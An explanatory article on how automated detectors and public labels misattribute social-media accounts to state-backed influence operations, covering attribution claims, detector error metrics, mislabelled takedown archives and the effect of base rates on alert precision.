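# False attribution in the automated detection of state-backed influence operations

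## What it means to call an account foreign-directed

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape what a target audience believes or does, usually by people who hide their part in it. Several governments run such operations on social media. Platforms, ministries and research firms look for them, often with automated tools, and sometimes identify the wrong person. On 23 November 2025, Israel's foreign ministry said on X that Motasem Dalloul, a journalist reporting from Gaza, was a fake who was really in Poland, because a new notice on his profile gave that country. Dalloul was in Gaza, as Soch Fact Check concluded, and he attributed the notice to a SIM card from a Polish-owned company.

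The ministry got Dalloul's location wrong and drew a conclusion about his honesty, but it did not claim that any government was paying him. Calling an account foreign-directed means claiming that a foreign state plans, orders or controls what the account does, which is a much bigger claim. An account does not meet that description just because it posts from abroad or strongly agrees with a foreign government.

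Researchers distinguish detection, which means finding accounts or posts that look inauthentic or coordinated, from attribution, which means saying who is responsible for them. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) reserves the word "attribution" for a methodical process of collecting evidence, assessing it and approving it for release. People often assign blame publicly without following this process. False attribution means naming a party as responsible when it is not, whether through a flawed investigation or a careless post.

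### Five claims in one label

A label that reads "foreign state operation" bundles together these claims:

1. The account is inauthentic: the person behind it lies about who they are.
2. It works in coordination with other accounts.
3. Someone abroad runs it.
4. That someone works for a particular organisation.
5. A state directs the organisation.

Any of these claims can be false even when every claim above it on the list is true. A student in Ohio who uses a soldier's photograph and an invented name to provoke people about immigration has an inauthentic account, but he acts alone. An advertising agency in Cleveland might run fifty such accounts for a state senate candidate, and these would be inauthentic and coordinated but entirely American. An exile in Toronto might post about an election in her home country from four accounts under invented names, because the police there know where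 her parents live. She is probably breaking the platform's rules, her accounts are coordinated, and she is writing from outside the country whose voters she addresses, but no organisation is behind her.

Even careful investigators can go wrong at the last step, from identifying who runs the accounts to naming a state. Suppose a marketing firm in Lisbon posts as forty invented Brazilians to praise a mine. An investigator would be right to attribute the accounts to the firm, but wrong to attribute them to the Portuguese state if the client is the mining company.

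A retired teacher may read a foreign state broadcaster every day and share three of its articles under her own name because she believes them. None of the five claims is true of her, and the only evidence against her is that her posts resemble an operation's posts. Nimmo, in *Network analysis and attribution*, treats that resemblance as a weak signal because many ordinary users passed on memes from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg, simply because the memes were catchy.

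Since the claims stack, so does the doubt. Writing C1 to C5 for the five claims,

P(whole label) = P(C1) × P(C2 given C1) × … × P(C5 given C1 to C4).

An investigator who is 90% sure at each of five steps should be about 59% sure that all five are right (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). At 95% a step, the figure is about 77%.

The list leaves out one complication, that real people can work for a fake organisation. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a bogus "Social Research Center" that Russian operators appeared to control through an invented identity. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited people in Latin America who did research in good faith and, on the available evidence, did not know whom they were working for. The centre can fairly be called foreign-directed, but applying the term to one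 of those researchers without further explanation would be badly misleading.

### Where a careful label stops

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) includes an example of a company deciding how much to claim about who was behind a group of accounts. A group of ChatGPT users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs (services that mask a user's location) and asked for comments in the voice of Americans angry that data centres were raising their electricity bills. They also uploaded a work report on building accounts that would evade platforms' detection systems. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely originated in China" and that the operators likely belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments among its clients. It did not claim that a provincial government had ordered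 the comments.

The other group used the vocabulary of Chinese police work and called its own accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for hired or organised commenters. OpenAI could not establish which institution these people belonged to, and wrote that they were likely supporting activities "aligned with the interests of" the Chinese Communist Party. That phrase describes content and would also fit a sincere admirer of Beijing living in Leeds, but the rest of the evidence rules out that explanation.

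Evidence that a network operates from a country does not by itself show that it works for that country's government. DiResta (2026) makes this point in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, drawing on years of analysing takedowns (a platform's removal of a whole network of accounts) at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Twitter's staff could see IP addresses, login patterns and device data, which might make them confident that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it or whether the government directed it. Nimmo describes a similar case, in which supposedly independent websites mainly copied articles from Iranian government sources. Investigators could attribute the sites to pro-Iranian actors but not to the Iranian government. Nimmo thinks a researcher who cannot answer "how can you prove it?" should not make the accusation.

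Platforms often trace an operation only as far as a contractor. Pamment and Smith counted the parties named in Disinfodex, a public database of takedowns, as it stood in February 2021. Public relations, marketing and communications companies made up about 21% of attributions, the largest single category. Governments made up 7%, and intelligence agencies and militaries another 13%. The companies presumably had clients, but finding out whether a client was a ministry, a political party or a private business would require payment records or private messages, which the platform does not hold.

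Public language tends to blur these distinctions. Pamment and Smith criticize undefined phrases such as "Kremlin-backed", which could mean anything from a direct order to a friendly attitude. Such phrases are tempting when the relationship is hard to describe, as with the Internet Research Agency. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin, owned the agency. The Russian government did not, but the agency probably acted on its behalf or under its instructions. Calling the agency "Kremlin-backed" lets a writer avoid specifying this relationship, and gives Putin room to deny involvement.

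International law has the strictest version of the fifth claim. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, reprinted in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, makes a state responsible for private people's conduct only if it instructed them to carry it out, or directed or controlled them as they did so. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control" and held that financing, training and equipping the contra rebels did not by itself make the United States responsible for their acts.

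*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legal attribution from two looser kinds, technical and political. Technical attribution traces an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure. Political attribution is a public statement of who is responsible, often based on intelligence or a reading of geopolitics, and it cannot on its own legally justify countermeasures. Labels on social media accounts are nearly always technical or political, so a reader who takes "directed by" in its legal sense will usually infer more than whoever applied the label has shown.

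### The kinds of error

The simplest false attribution mistakes an organic account, one that an ordinary user or institution runs on its own behalf, for an operation. This happened to Dalloul and, in the same week, to the US Department of Homeland Security, when users shared screenshots and recordings that supposedly showed its X account in Tel Aviv. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, called this fake news and said X had not displayed a location on any government account of that type, according to Middle East Eye's *Gaza journalist falsely accused of 'fake reporting' by Israel* (2025).

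A real operation can also be labelled foreign when it is domestic. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) describes thousands of short comments on TikTok and Facebook that praised President Marcos of the Philippines or attacked his vice-president. OpenAI had the prompts and sales pitches, and connected the comments to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. Someone who saw only the comments under a news story could have attributed them to any number of foreign governments.

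Commercial accounts may be the easiest to mistake for state-run ones, because their operators really are abroad and pretending to be someone else. X's location notices placed an account called @American in Pakistan and an Ivanka Trump fan account in Nigeria. In Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025), DiResta and Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, both attribute most of this to money, since American political rage attracts clicks that generate income. By contrast, Laura Loomer, an influencer close to Donald Trump, took one pro-Trump account's Turkish location as evidence of a "Muslim Brotherhood psyop".

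An investigator can correctly conclude that a state is behind an operation but name the wrong state. Operators sometimes cause this mistake deliberately. The mistake blames an innocent government and lets the guilty one escape blame.

The opposite error is to miss a real operation, or to take it for local opinion. The October 2026 disclosures also covered seven invented journalists, run from Iran as far as OpenAI could tell, who placed nearly 100 articles on about a dozen websites. The earliest dated from July 2025, so some editors had been publishing them for over a year. Linvill and his colleagues had long suspected that certain accounts posting as British citizens about Scottish independence belonged to the Iranian government. Anyone who believed the profiles would have counted them as Scots. X's notices later showed that one of the accounts had connected through an Iranian version of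 the app. The same signal had misled a ministry about Dalloul, but it was useful here because Linvill already had other evidence.

A researcher who names a state only when the proof meets a legal standard will make few false accusations but will also let many operations pass as public opinion.

### Who issues labels, and in what form

The most modest form is a location label on a profile. X's "About this account" notice gives an account's country or region and does not mention influence operations. X infers the location from the user's aggregated IP addresses, and Social Media Today reported that the company has admitted errors. In *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), Human Rights Watch objects that X has released too little about its criteria for anyone to judge the result.

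In a late August 2026 announcement, X described a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. X attributed the bot farm to "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts", but "Chinese" could refer to a location, a nationality or a government.

Research firms usually have less data than platforms and write longer reports. Graphika's *The #Americans*, from October 2026, applies the label "Spamouflage-linked" to three sets of accounts posing as US voters. Spamouflage is the analysts' name for a long-running pro-Beijing network, so the label ties the accounts to a known operation and leaves the reader to infer which state is behind them. AI companies, which are newer to this work, see text being drafted, including prompts and internal reports that no social network would receive, but they often see only part of what happened to the text afterwards.

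Governments can put a label in a sanctions notice, an intelligence summary or a minister's post. Israel's Diaspora Affairs Ministry based a formal analysis on X's notices and concluded that most accounts claiming to post from Gaza or the West Bank operate from abroad or from places nobody can verify, according to Ynetnews' *Most X accounts claiming to post from Gaza are run abroad*. Any errors in the notices would also affect the ministry's conclusion.

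Ordinary users also label accounts as foreign-directed, in great numbers and with no set procedure. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examines viral claims that strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company, had silenced Russian bots. The claims appeared in stories involving Germany's AfD, the MAGA movement and Reform UK. Graphika found no notable decline in activity.

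These groups repeat one another's labels, which makes the labels look better supported than they are. Among the 59 research reports from 2017 to 2020 that Pamment and Smith read, 19 made their own attribution, 26 repeated somebody else's and ten added evidence to somebody else's. Frameworks for grading confidence exist, but only ten of the reports gave a confidence level, which was high in eight and medium in two. Most of the others presented their attributions as fact, even where the researchers admitted they could not verify them.

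### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Much of the sorting happens before any person looks. A detector gives each account a score and flags those above some threshold, and researchers test it on accounts whose true nature they believe they know. Suppose 100 accounts, of which 20 belong to an operation:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation accounts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Organic accounts | 8 | 72 | 80 |
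| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

- Recall is the share of operation accounts that the detector flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of organic accounts that it wrongly flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to the operation: 16 of 24, or 67%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73.

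In the table, one flag in three is wrong even though the false-positive rate is 10%, because there are four times as many organic accounts as foreign-directed ones. People often misread a 10% false-positive rate as meaning that one flag in ten is wrong.

With a stricter threshold, the same detector might flag only 12 accounts, 11 of them correctly. Precision would then rise to 92% and the false-positive rate would drop to about 1%, but recall would fall to 55% and F1 to 0.69. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures the scoring without fixing a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one operation account and one organic account in which the operation account has the higher score. If that happens in 1,440 of the 1,600 pairs, the AUC is 0.90. Random scores would give about 0.5.

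All of these numbers concern whether an account belongs to an operation, so if the 16 accounts in the table work for one government and the published label names another, the detector's recall is still 80%.

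## How automated detectors flag accounts and how often they err

Most automated detectors are trained on accounts already linked to influence operations. In October 2018 Twitter began publishing archives of accounts that it had removed and linked to states, together with their posts. Researchers use these takedown archives as examples of influence operations and collect organic accounts, known as controls, for comparison. For every account in both groups they compute features such as the share of its posts that are retweets or the average length of its sentences. A learning algorithm then finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups, and the detector uses that combination to score new accounts.

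Whoever sets the threshold for a flag chooses which mistakes to tolerate. The detector in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) goes through an account's history post by post and can wait, flag or pass. It earns 1 point for a correct verdict, loses 1 for flagging an organic account, loses 2 for passing an operation account, and loses a small amount for each wait. If the evidence so far gives an account a probability p of belonging to an operation, flagging earns p − (1 − p) points on average and passing earns (1 − p) − 2p. Ignoring the penalty for waiting, flagging scores higher when p is above 0.4. If the other two penalties were swapped, the threshold would be 0.6. A 40% chance is a sensible reason for an analyst to look at an account but a terrible reason to name it in public, and a flag doesn't show which use its threshold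 suits.

### Where the organic accounts come from

A flag means only that an account looks more like the archive than like the controls, so the controls matter as much as the archive. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), Seckin, Pote and colleagues assembled controls for 26 Twitter campaigns. These controls comprise about 303,000 accounts with more than 13 million posts. For every hashtag a campaign had used, they found other accounts that used it on the same day and downloaded up to 100 of each account's posts from that day. If an operation account tweeted #election on 10 September 2019, anyone else who did so that day could become a control. The detector therefore has to distinguish an operation from people discussing the same subject, which is much harder than distinguishing it from people discussing something unrelated.

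Seckin and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their control accounts. The data include an operation account's whole timeline, which can run to years, but may include only a few days of a control's. A detector could do well in a test by picking up on that difference instead of on propaganda. In the median campaign, the controls used only 31% of the operation's hashtags and covered 44% of its dates. Operation accounts that never used hashtags have no proper counterparts among the controls.

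Popular hashtags also bring in very active users, some of whom are engaged in deceptive activity. The dataset's documentation gives the example of #crypto, which would include spammers promoting a cryptocurrency. The dataset labels these accounts organic, so flags on them count as false positives. The accounts would be fake and coordinated, but the archive's labels concern work for a state. Anyone who published the flags as evidence of state backing would be misreporting a cryptocurrency scam as foreign interference.

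### Content classifiers

Detectors fall into three broad families, according to whether they look at what an account writes, how it behaves or whom it resembles.

A content classifier analyzes what an account writes. *X-Troll* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to convert each post in an account's timeline into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combines these into one representation, giving the most informative posts the most weight. The researchers tuned the model on posts that experts had annotated for evaluative language and propaganda techniques. The evaluative language annotations mark whom a post targets, how warmly or harshly, and what persona the writer adopts. The propaganda annotations mark emotionally loaded words, partisan views presented as common sense, and doubt cast on credible sources without any alternative. The system returns a verdict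 and a short explanation that draws on the phrases behind it.

All of those techniques are familiar from elections. A nurses' union that calls a pay offer "an insult no decent person would accept" has used two of them. The classifier therefore has to rely on differences in degree and target, which it learned from particular campaigns.

X-Troll has a second classifier that attributes each flagged account to one of a set of known campaigns. It would assign a campaign even to an account that was wrongly flagged or whose real operator is missing from the set.

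### Behavioural models

A behavioural model classifies an account by what it does and when, mostly ignoring what it writes. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) tests this approach on Reddit, whose 2017 transparency report listed 944 accounts with suspected links to the Internet Research Agency. Most of these had no visible activity, and only 99 had enough to study. The paper represents each user's history as a sequence of situations and responses. For instance, a user who has just received a hostile reply might wait, answer in kind or start a new thread. With 12 situations and 6 responses, each history reduces to a table of 72 probabilities, which the classifier takes as input.

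The researchers matched the 99 trolls with 99 ordinary users who had histories of similar length, and repeated this 25 times with new ordinary users. The best behavioural model reached a median macro-F1 of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a classifier that used only text. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for trolls and for ordinary users, and random guessing on a balanced test gives about 50%. Given only the first three actions, the simplest behavioural model still scored 91.4%, while the text classifier fell to 74.2%.

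The trolls rarely replied to anyone. In the largest subgroup, 50 of the 99 accounts, about 85% of the median account's actions were starting new threads. About a quarter of the trolls' posts came within a minute of the previous one, compared with an eighth of ordinary users' posts.

These are strong results, but they come from 99 accounts linked to one agency on one platform. A local newspaper that uses Reddit only to post its stories would also start many threads and write few replies.

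### Coordination networks

The remaining family of detectors compares accounts with one another. These methods all assume that genuine users act independently, so unexpected similarity between accounts hints at coordination (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023, *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*).

A small invented example shows how the method works. One operator runs the accounts Ana, Bruno and Carla. Dot and Ed are real people who volunteer at the same animal shelter. In one week the five accounts share these links:

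| Link | Shared by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A national newspaper's election story | All five | ln(5/5) = 0 |
| A viral dog video | Bruno, Carla, Dot, Ed | ln(5/4) = 0.22 |
| An attack on a minister, from an obscure website | Ana, Bruno, Carla | ln(5/3) = 0.51 |
| Another attack from the same website | Ana, Bruno | ln(5/2) = 0.92 |
| The shelter's appeal for blankets | Dot, Ed | ln(5/2) = 0.92 |

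The first two columns link each account to the items it shared. The weight is the natural logarithm of the number of accounts divided by the number that shared the link, so rare links count for more. The newspaper story has a weight of zero because every account shared it, so it cannot distinguish one account from another.

The next step is to compute the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts. This is the sum of the squared weights of the links they have in common, divided by the product of the accounts' lengths. An account's length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of all its links. Bruno and Carla have the dog video and one attack in common, so their sum is 0.05 + 0.26 = 0.31. Their lengths are 1.07 and 0.56, so their similarity is 0.31 ÷ (1.07 × 0.56), or about 0.52. Cosine similarity runs from 0 for accounts with no links in common to 1 for accounts with the same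 mix of links.

The other pairs come out as follows:

- Ana and Bruno: 0.98
- Ana and Carla: 0.45
- Dot and Ed: 1.00
- Any pair with one account from each group: below 0.1

Cutting every connection weaker than 0.4 leaves two clusters, one with Ana, Bruno and Carla and the other with Dot and Ed.

The method flags every account in the operation, but it also flags Dot and Ed, two real people who both like animals and whose accounts are the most similar pair of all. Raising the similarity threshold to 0.9 to reduce false positives would drop Carla, who is fake, and still flag Dot and Ed.

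Real systems handle many thousands of accounts, factor in how often each one shared an item, and repeat the process for retweets, hashtags and similar wording. Luceri and colleagues tested five such traces on Twitter operations from six countries. With earlier researchers' strict settings, average AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Tuning the settings on labelled data raised the range only to 0.52–0.72. Merging all five networks and ranking accounts by their centrality in the combined network raised AUC to 0.84.

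That improvement did not carry over to a wider set of campaigns. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, used the 26 campaigns for which Seckin's team had collected controls. When they merged the networks, at least 60% of possible account pairs in every campaign were connected, so being central was little evidence that an account belonged to an operation. They instead shuffled the data a thousand times to see how much similarity chance would produce, kept only the connections stronger than that, and counted how many kinds of behaviour still connected each pair. The median AUC was 0.56, rising to 0.64 when they added the apps that accounts posted from. Some campaigns are very small (one has four operation accounts and 555 controls), which makes this test harder than the six-country one.

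Pote and colleagues note that shared tools also cause problems because popular apps create incidental similarity between accounts. In a separate map of apps with overlapping users, Turkish and Russian posting tools were in the same cluster only because some customers of each also used Hootsuite, a commercial post-scheduling service.

The assumption that genuine users act independently is weakest for people who organise openly. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2017), Twitter said that "it's much trickier to identify non-automated coordination" and that the risk of silencing legitimate activity was much higher.

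### What happens with an unfamiliar operation

A deployed detector will encounter operations missing from the archive it was trained on. Tian and Rizoiu's November 2026 study measures how much this worsens detection. They used 20 Twitter campaigns published between October 2018 and February 2021, training on 12 and holding back eight for testing. The controls were real users matched to the campaigns by topic and posting volume. Half the accounts in each test belonged to operations, a far higher share than on any real platform.

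In one study, detectors that used the text of posts, the way posts spread, or both scored a mean F1 of 0.84 to 0.92 when trained and tested on the same actor. When trained on one actor and tested on another, they scored 0.52 to 0.55, barely better than guessing. Most of the patterns they had learned were specific to one actor.

The researchers then trained their own detector on both simulated and archived operators. The table gives macro-F1 scores for this detector and three others. "Static" is their detector trained only on the archived accounts, and IOHunter is an earlier system that combines a coordination network with a language model.

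| Detector | Training campaigns, new accounts | Known actor, later period | Unseen actor | Unseen actor, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Static | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| New detector | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The scores in the first column are so close that a buyer would learn almost nothing from them about how the products handle a new actor. The new detector clearly beats static training on unseen actors, but its 0.02 lead over IOHunter is smaller than the variation between training runs (about 0.03 for each), so I would call that a tie.

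Against the simulated operators, the new detector cut the share of missed accounts from 43% to 15%, but false alarms fell only from 12% to 10%, so most of the improvement in the table does little for organic users.

The new detector's gain in catching accounts also varied by operation. Tian and Rizoiu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the controls, then ran it over four complete archives. On the Internet Research Agency's 2018 accounts, the statically trained detector already caught 90%. On accounts linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, it caught 42%, and the new detector caught 73%. The GRU accounts mostly wrote their own posts, and only 14% of their tweets were retweets. The 42% is surprising because, by the researchers' measure of posting behaviour, the GRU was the group closest to the agency, on which the detectors had plenty of training data.

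Detectors also perform worse as their training data age. On test accounts from 2021, static training scored 0.74 when the training data included 2020 and 0.55 when they stopped at 2019. The new detector's score fell from 0.86 to 0.79. The Twitter archives used in these studies end in 2022 at the latest, so detectors trained on them today face a much longer gap between the training data and the accounts they classify.

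### The 94% figure

*Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results for a classifier that identified up to 94% of accounts from campaigns it had not seen. The classifier uses 45 features of an account, including its posting hours, writing style, share of retweets and posting apps. Trained on the Internet Research Agency's 2018 accounts, it caught 24,247 of 25,667 accounts from other campaigns. It wrongly flagged 11 of 629 ordinary users, or 1.75%.

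The tests are too different to show whether this system is better than the ones in the table. The 94% is recall, which is measured only on operation accounts, whereas macro-F1 also falls when a detector flags organic users. It is also the result from the best of 19 training campaigns. Some others worked poorly, notably one with almost no accounts to learn from.

The studies differ most in their controls. Saeed and colleagues drew theirs from a 1% random sample of public tweets, while Tian and Rizoiu matched theirs by topic and activity. A random Twitter user may post about dinner, exams or a football club in any language, and is fairly easy to tell from a political troll. In real use, a detector has to distinguish trolls from genuine users who post all day about the same election.

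The random sample also introduced a language gap. Only about 27% of the ordinary users were English-speaking, against roughly 63% of the operation accounts, and the classifier used language as a feature. Saeed's team acknowledge that this imbalance could bias the model, and they tested it on campaigns with different proportions of English speakers to reduce the risk. Still, the choice of control accounts probably explains much of the difference between the 1.75% and 10% false-positive rates, though measuring how much would require running both detectors on the same accounts.

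The researchers also tried their system on unlabelled users. Of 2,696 accounts that had posted through an app imitating "Twitter for Android", the classifier marked 116 as possible members of state-backed operations. The researchers say they have no definite proof. Their evidence is that the marked accounts resemble known members, for example by posting the same motivational quotes.

The words most typical of the 116 accounts include two Arabic words for addressing or naming God, which the researchers read as a possible sign that somebody was exploiting religious feeling. They also include the Spanish for "equality" and "8m", shorthand for the International Women's Day marches, as well as "followers", "unfollowers" and "stats", which seem to come from the automatic posts of follower-counting apps. Some of these accounts may well have belonged to an operation, but devout Muslims, Spanish feminists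 and people who track their follower counts would produce the same list.

### Errors in the archives

All these scores treat the archive's labels as the truth. The labels are a platform's conclusions, and platforms have sometimes changed their minds.

The best-documented case concerns 228 accounts that Twitter first listed as part of Russia's Internet Research Agency. In February 2019 it removed them from the Russian data because it now believed a different network, in Venezuela, had run them. According to Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019), company officials said the accounts shared several traits with the Russian ones, including having signed up using the same relatively obscure broadband phone provider.

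The 228 misidentified accounts were central to an apparent surge of Russian activity in 2017, the year after the presidential election, and the mistake spread before it was corrected. In August 2018 the Senate Intelligence Committee displayed an exhibit showing the surge. Bloomberg News had reported that recycled stories from one partisan website made up as much as 95% of the Internet Research Agency's English-language tweets in October 2017. After the correction, researchers at Clemson University, who had built their own database of the agency's output, concluded that the surge had never happened. Twitter's original announcement (Twitter, 2018) still gives a total of 3,841 Russian accounts, with a footnote saying that 228 of them were misidentified.

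Twitter also had to revise its label for a set of Venezuelan accounts. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), in January 2019 Twitter removed 764 accounts in Venezuela that it could not tie to a government campaign but thought behaved like possible Internet Research Agency accounts. In June 2019 it added 33 connected accounts and said that, although early signs had pointed to the Russian agency, the operator seemed to have been a commercial entity in Venezuela. The archive of "state-backed" operations therefore contains accounts that Twitter itself attributed to a business.

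Researchers still use these accounts as examples of state activity. The list of 19 state-sponsored campaigns in the 94% study includes Venezuelan sets of 764 and 33 accounts. The researchers used the set of 33 to test their system when operation accounts are scarce, and it scored 99.5% accuracy. This suggests the system is good at finding accounts like those 33, but it is little evidence that the system can detect state involvement.

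The same June 2019 release included 130 fake accounts that Twitter linked to a Catalan pro-independence party, Esquerra Republicana de Catalunya. The operation was real but domestic, so a detector trained on data that includes these accounts will learn the habits of party activists as well as those of intelligence services.

The archive's labels also leave out the uncertainty of the original attributions. When Twitter announced the suspension of 2,617 accounts in 2019, it wrote only that it believed they "may have origins in Iran", but a training set labels each account as either part of the operation or not.

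Sometimes an account labeled as state-backed belongs to an ordinary person. In October 2017 Twitter suspended Robert Delaware, an American, and the House Intelligence Committee then published his handle on a list of 2,753 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Russian troll farm. Twitter told the technology site Motherboard that it was confident in its method. It reinstated him after Motherboard published the story, but would not say whether the list contained other mistakes. A few months later Twitter said it had restored "a few" of its suspended accounts to legitimate users.

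Even a correctly labeled account can contain posts that were not propaganda. The archives include everything an account ever published, so if an operator hijacked an account, the original owner's posts also count as examples of propaganda. Twitter says it checks its datasets for compromised accounts, but this removes only accounts that should not be in the archive and leaves in the pre-hijacking posts of those that should.

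The Reddit study may have found another labelling error. Its models consistently classed three of the 99 trolls as ordinary users, including one whose actions were 77.5% replies. The researchers read the three accounts' posts and found no clear signs of state influence. Reddit may have flagged them by mistake, or it may have had evidence that outsiders cannot see, such as IP addresses. The scoring counts all three as misses, so if Reddit was wrong, a detector that repeated its mistake would score higher than one that avoided it.

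Archives also omit operations that nobody caught. Schneider and colleagues warn that Reddit's labels may lean towards tactics that are easy to spot automatically. A detector trained on them will be good at finding those same tactics. Accounts from an undiscovered operation may also be among the controls, in which case the detector learns to treat that operation's methods as normal. Saeed's team say they cannot rule this out for their own controls.

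### Ordinary users who resemble operations

In June 2019 Twitter warned researchers against searching for accounts that look like the ones in its archives. It said many operators imitate legitimate users, so such a search "often wrongly captures legitimate voices". The features used in the studies above suggest which legitimate users would be captured, although the studies do not test these groups separately.

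Newsroom accounts are obvious candidates for false flags because they can behave like campaign accounts. On average, 30% of the messages in the campaigns that Saeed's team studied came through scheduling apps such as Hootsuite and TweetDeck, which news organisations also use. Several people may run one newsroom account from several devices, which can increase the number of posting apps, a feature in the classifier. Local papers that carry the same agency story publish the same text within minutes of each other. The Internet Research Agency also ran fake local news accounts with names like "TodayPittsburgh", so the training data contain imitations of the genuine accounts that a detector should not flag.

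Detectors can also wrongly flag other people who schedule their posts. A café owner who uses an app to schedule a month of posts in one evening will post at precise times, reply to few people and then go quiet.

Campaigners also coordinate on purpose, as when a charity asks its supporters to post the same sentence with the same hashtag at noon and to tag every member of a parliamentary committee. The operation accounts in the 94% study averaged about nine mentions of other users per tweet, against 0.6 for ordinary users. Mentions per tweet and the share of retweets were the two features that best separated the groups. A supporter who follows the charity's instructions will look suspicious for her mentions and, if she also retweets the charity's posts, perhaps for her share of retweets. She will also cluster with everyone else who took part in a coordination network.

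Fan groups do much the same for a singer or a football club, often with more discipline. The archives already mix fan content with political content. Pote's team found a cluster of accounts that used a bot service to post both K-pop material and attacks on Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman whom Chinese operations regularly target.

People who write in a second language are at risk for a different reason. The 94% study's features include the number of very common words such as "the" and "is", the ratio of grammatical words to other words, and the length of words and sentences. Operation accounts used an average of 1.42 common words per tweet, compared with 1.90 for other accounts. Polish and Russian have no articles, and their speakers often omit articles in English, which would lower the count. The classifier also treats the language of the profile description and the language of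 the account as separate features. An immigrant who describes herself in Polish and posts in English would have an unusual combination.

An overall false-positive rate can hide much higher rates for particular types of account. For example, a detector tested on 1,000 controls, 20 of them newsrooms, might flag 15 of the newsrooms and 85 of the other 980 accounts. Its false-positive rate would be 10% overall, the same as in the 2026 study, but 75% for newsrooms.

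## What an alert is worth when operations are rare

If there are four organic accounts for every operation account, a 10% false-positive rate is enough to make one flag in three wrong. On a real platform, the ratio of organic to operation accounts is much higher.

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and an operation runs 1,000 of them, a base rate of 0.1%. The platform's detector flags 85% of the operation's accounts and 10% of organic ones, the same rates as Tian and Rizoiu's detector had against simulated operators.

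| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation accounts | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Organic accounts | 99,900 | 899,100 | 999,000 |
| Total | 100,750 | 899,250 | 1,000,000 |

A flagged account picked at random has a 0.84% chance (850 in 100,750) of belonging to the operation. Publishing the whole list would mean accusing about 118 organic users for every operation account. The detector is still useful, because a flagged account is about eight times as likely as the average account to belong to the operation.

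A stricter detector would still raise mostly false alerts. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, tested one on Reddit that caught 47% of operation accounts and flagged 1% of organic ones. On the imaginary platform, it would raise 470 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, a precision of about 4.5%, and it would miss more than half of the operation accounts.

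To reach 90% precision while catching 850 operation accounts, a detector could raise only about 94 false alerts among 999,000 organic accounts, or one in roughly 10,600. Most published tests are too small to show that a detector is this good. The study that reported 94% recall tested its classifier on 629 ordinary users. One false alert in that group would be a rate of 0.16%, about 17 times too high, and even zero false alerts would not rule out a rate several times higher than the one-in-10,600 limit.

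### Bayes' rule

The same calculation works for any population. Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Out of all accounts, a share πR are operation accounts that the detector flags, and a share (1 − π)F are organic accounts that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easier to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 gives odds of 1 to 999, and an alert multiplies them:

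odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (R ÷ F)

R ÷ F is the alert's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an alert is for an account in an operation than for an organic one. It is 8.5 for the detector with 85% recall and 47 for the stricter one. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/999 by 47 gives odds of about 0.047, which is a probability of 4.5%, as before.

Laboratory tests measure R and F. The odds before the alert depend on where the detector is used, and a better test score does not change them. People who judge an alert by R and F alone commit the base-rate fallacy, which the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel analysed in 1980. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures the effect in a dataset already in use.

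The base rate on a real platform is uncertain, so a single precision figure is misleading. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about defences against AI-generated fakes, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. Here is that range for the three detectors above:

| Base rate | R = 85%, F = 10% | R = 47%, F = 1% | R = 85%, F = 1 in 10,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
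| 1 in 10 | 49% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.9% | 32% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.84% | 4.5% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.5% | 47% |

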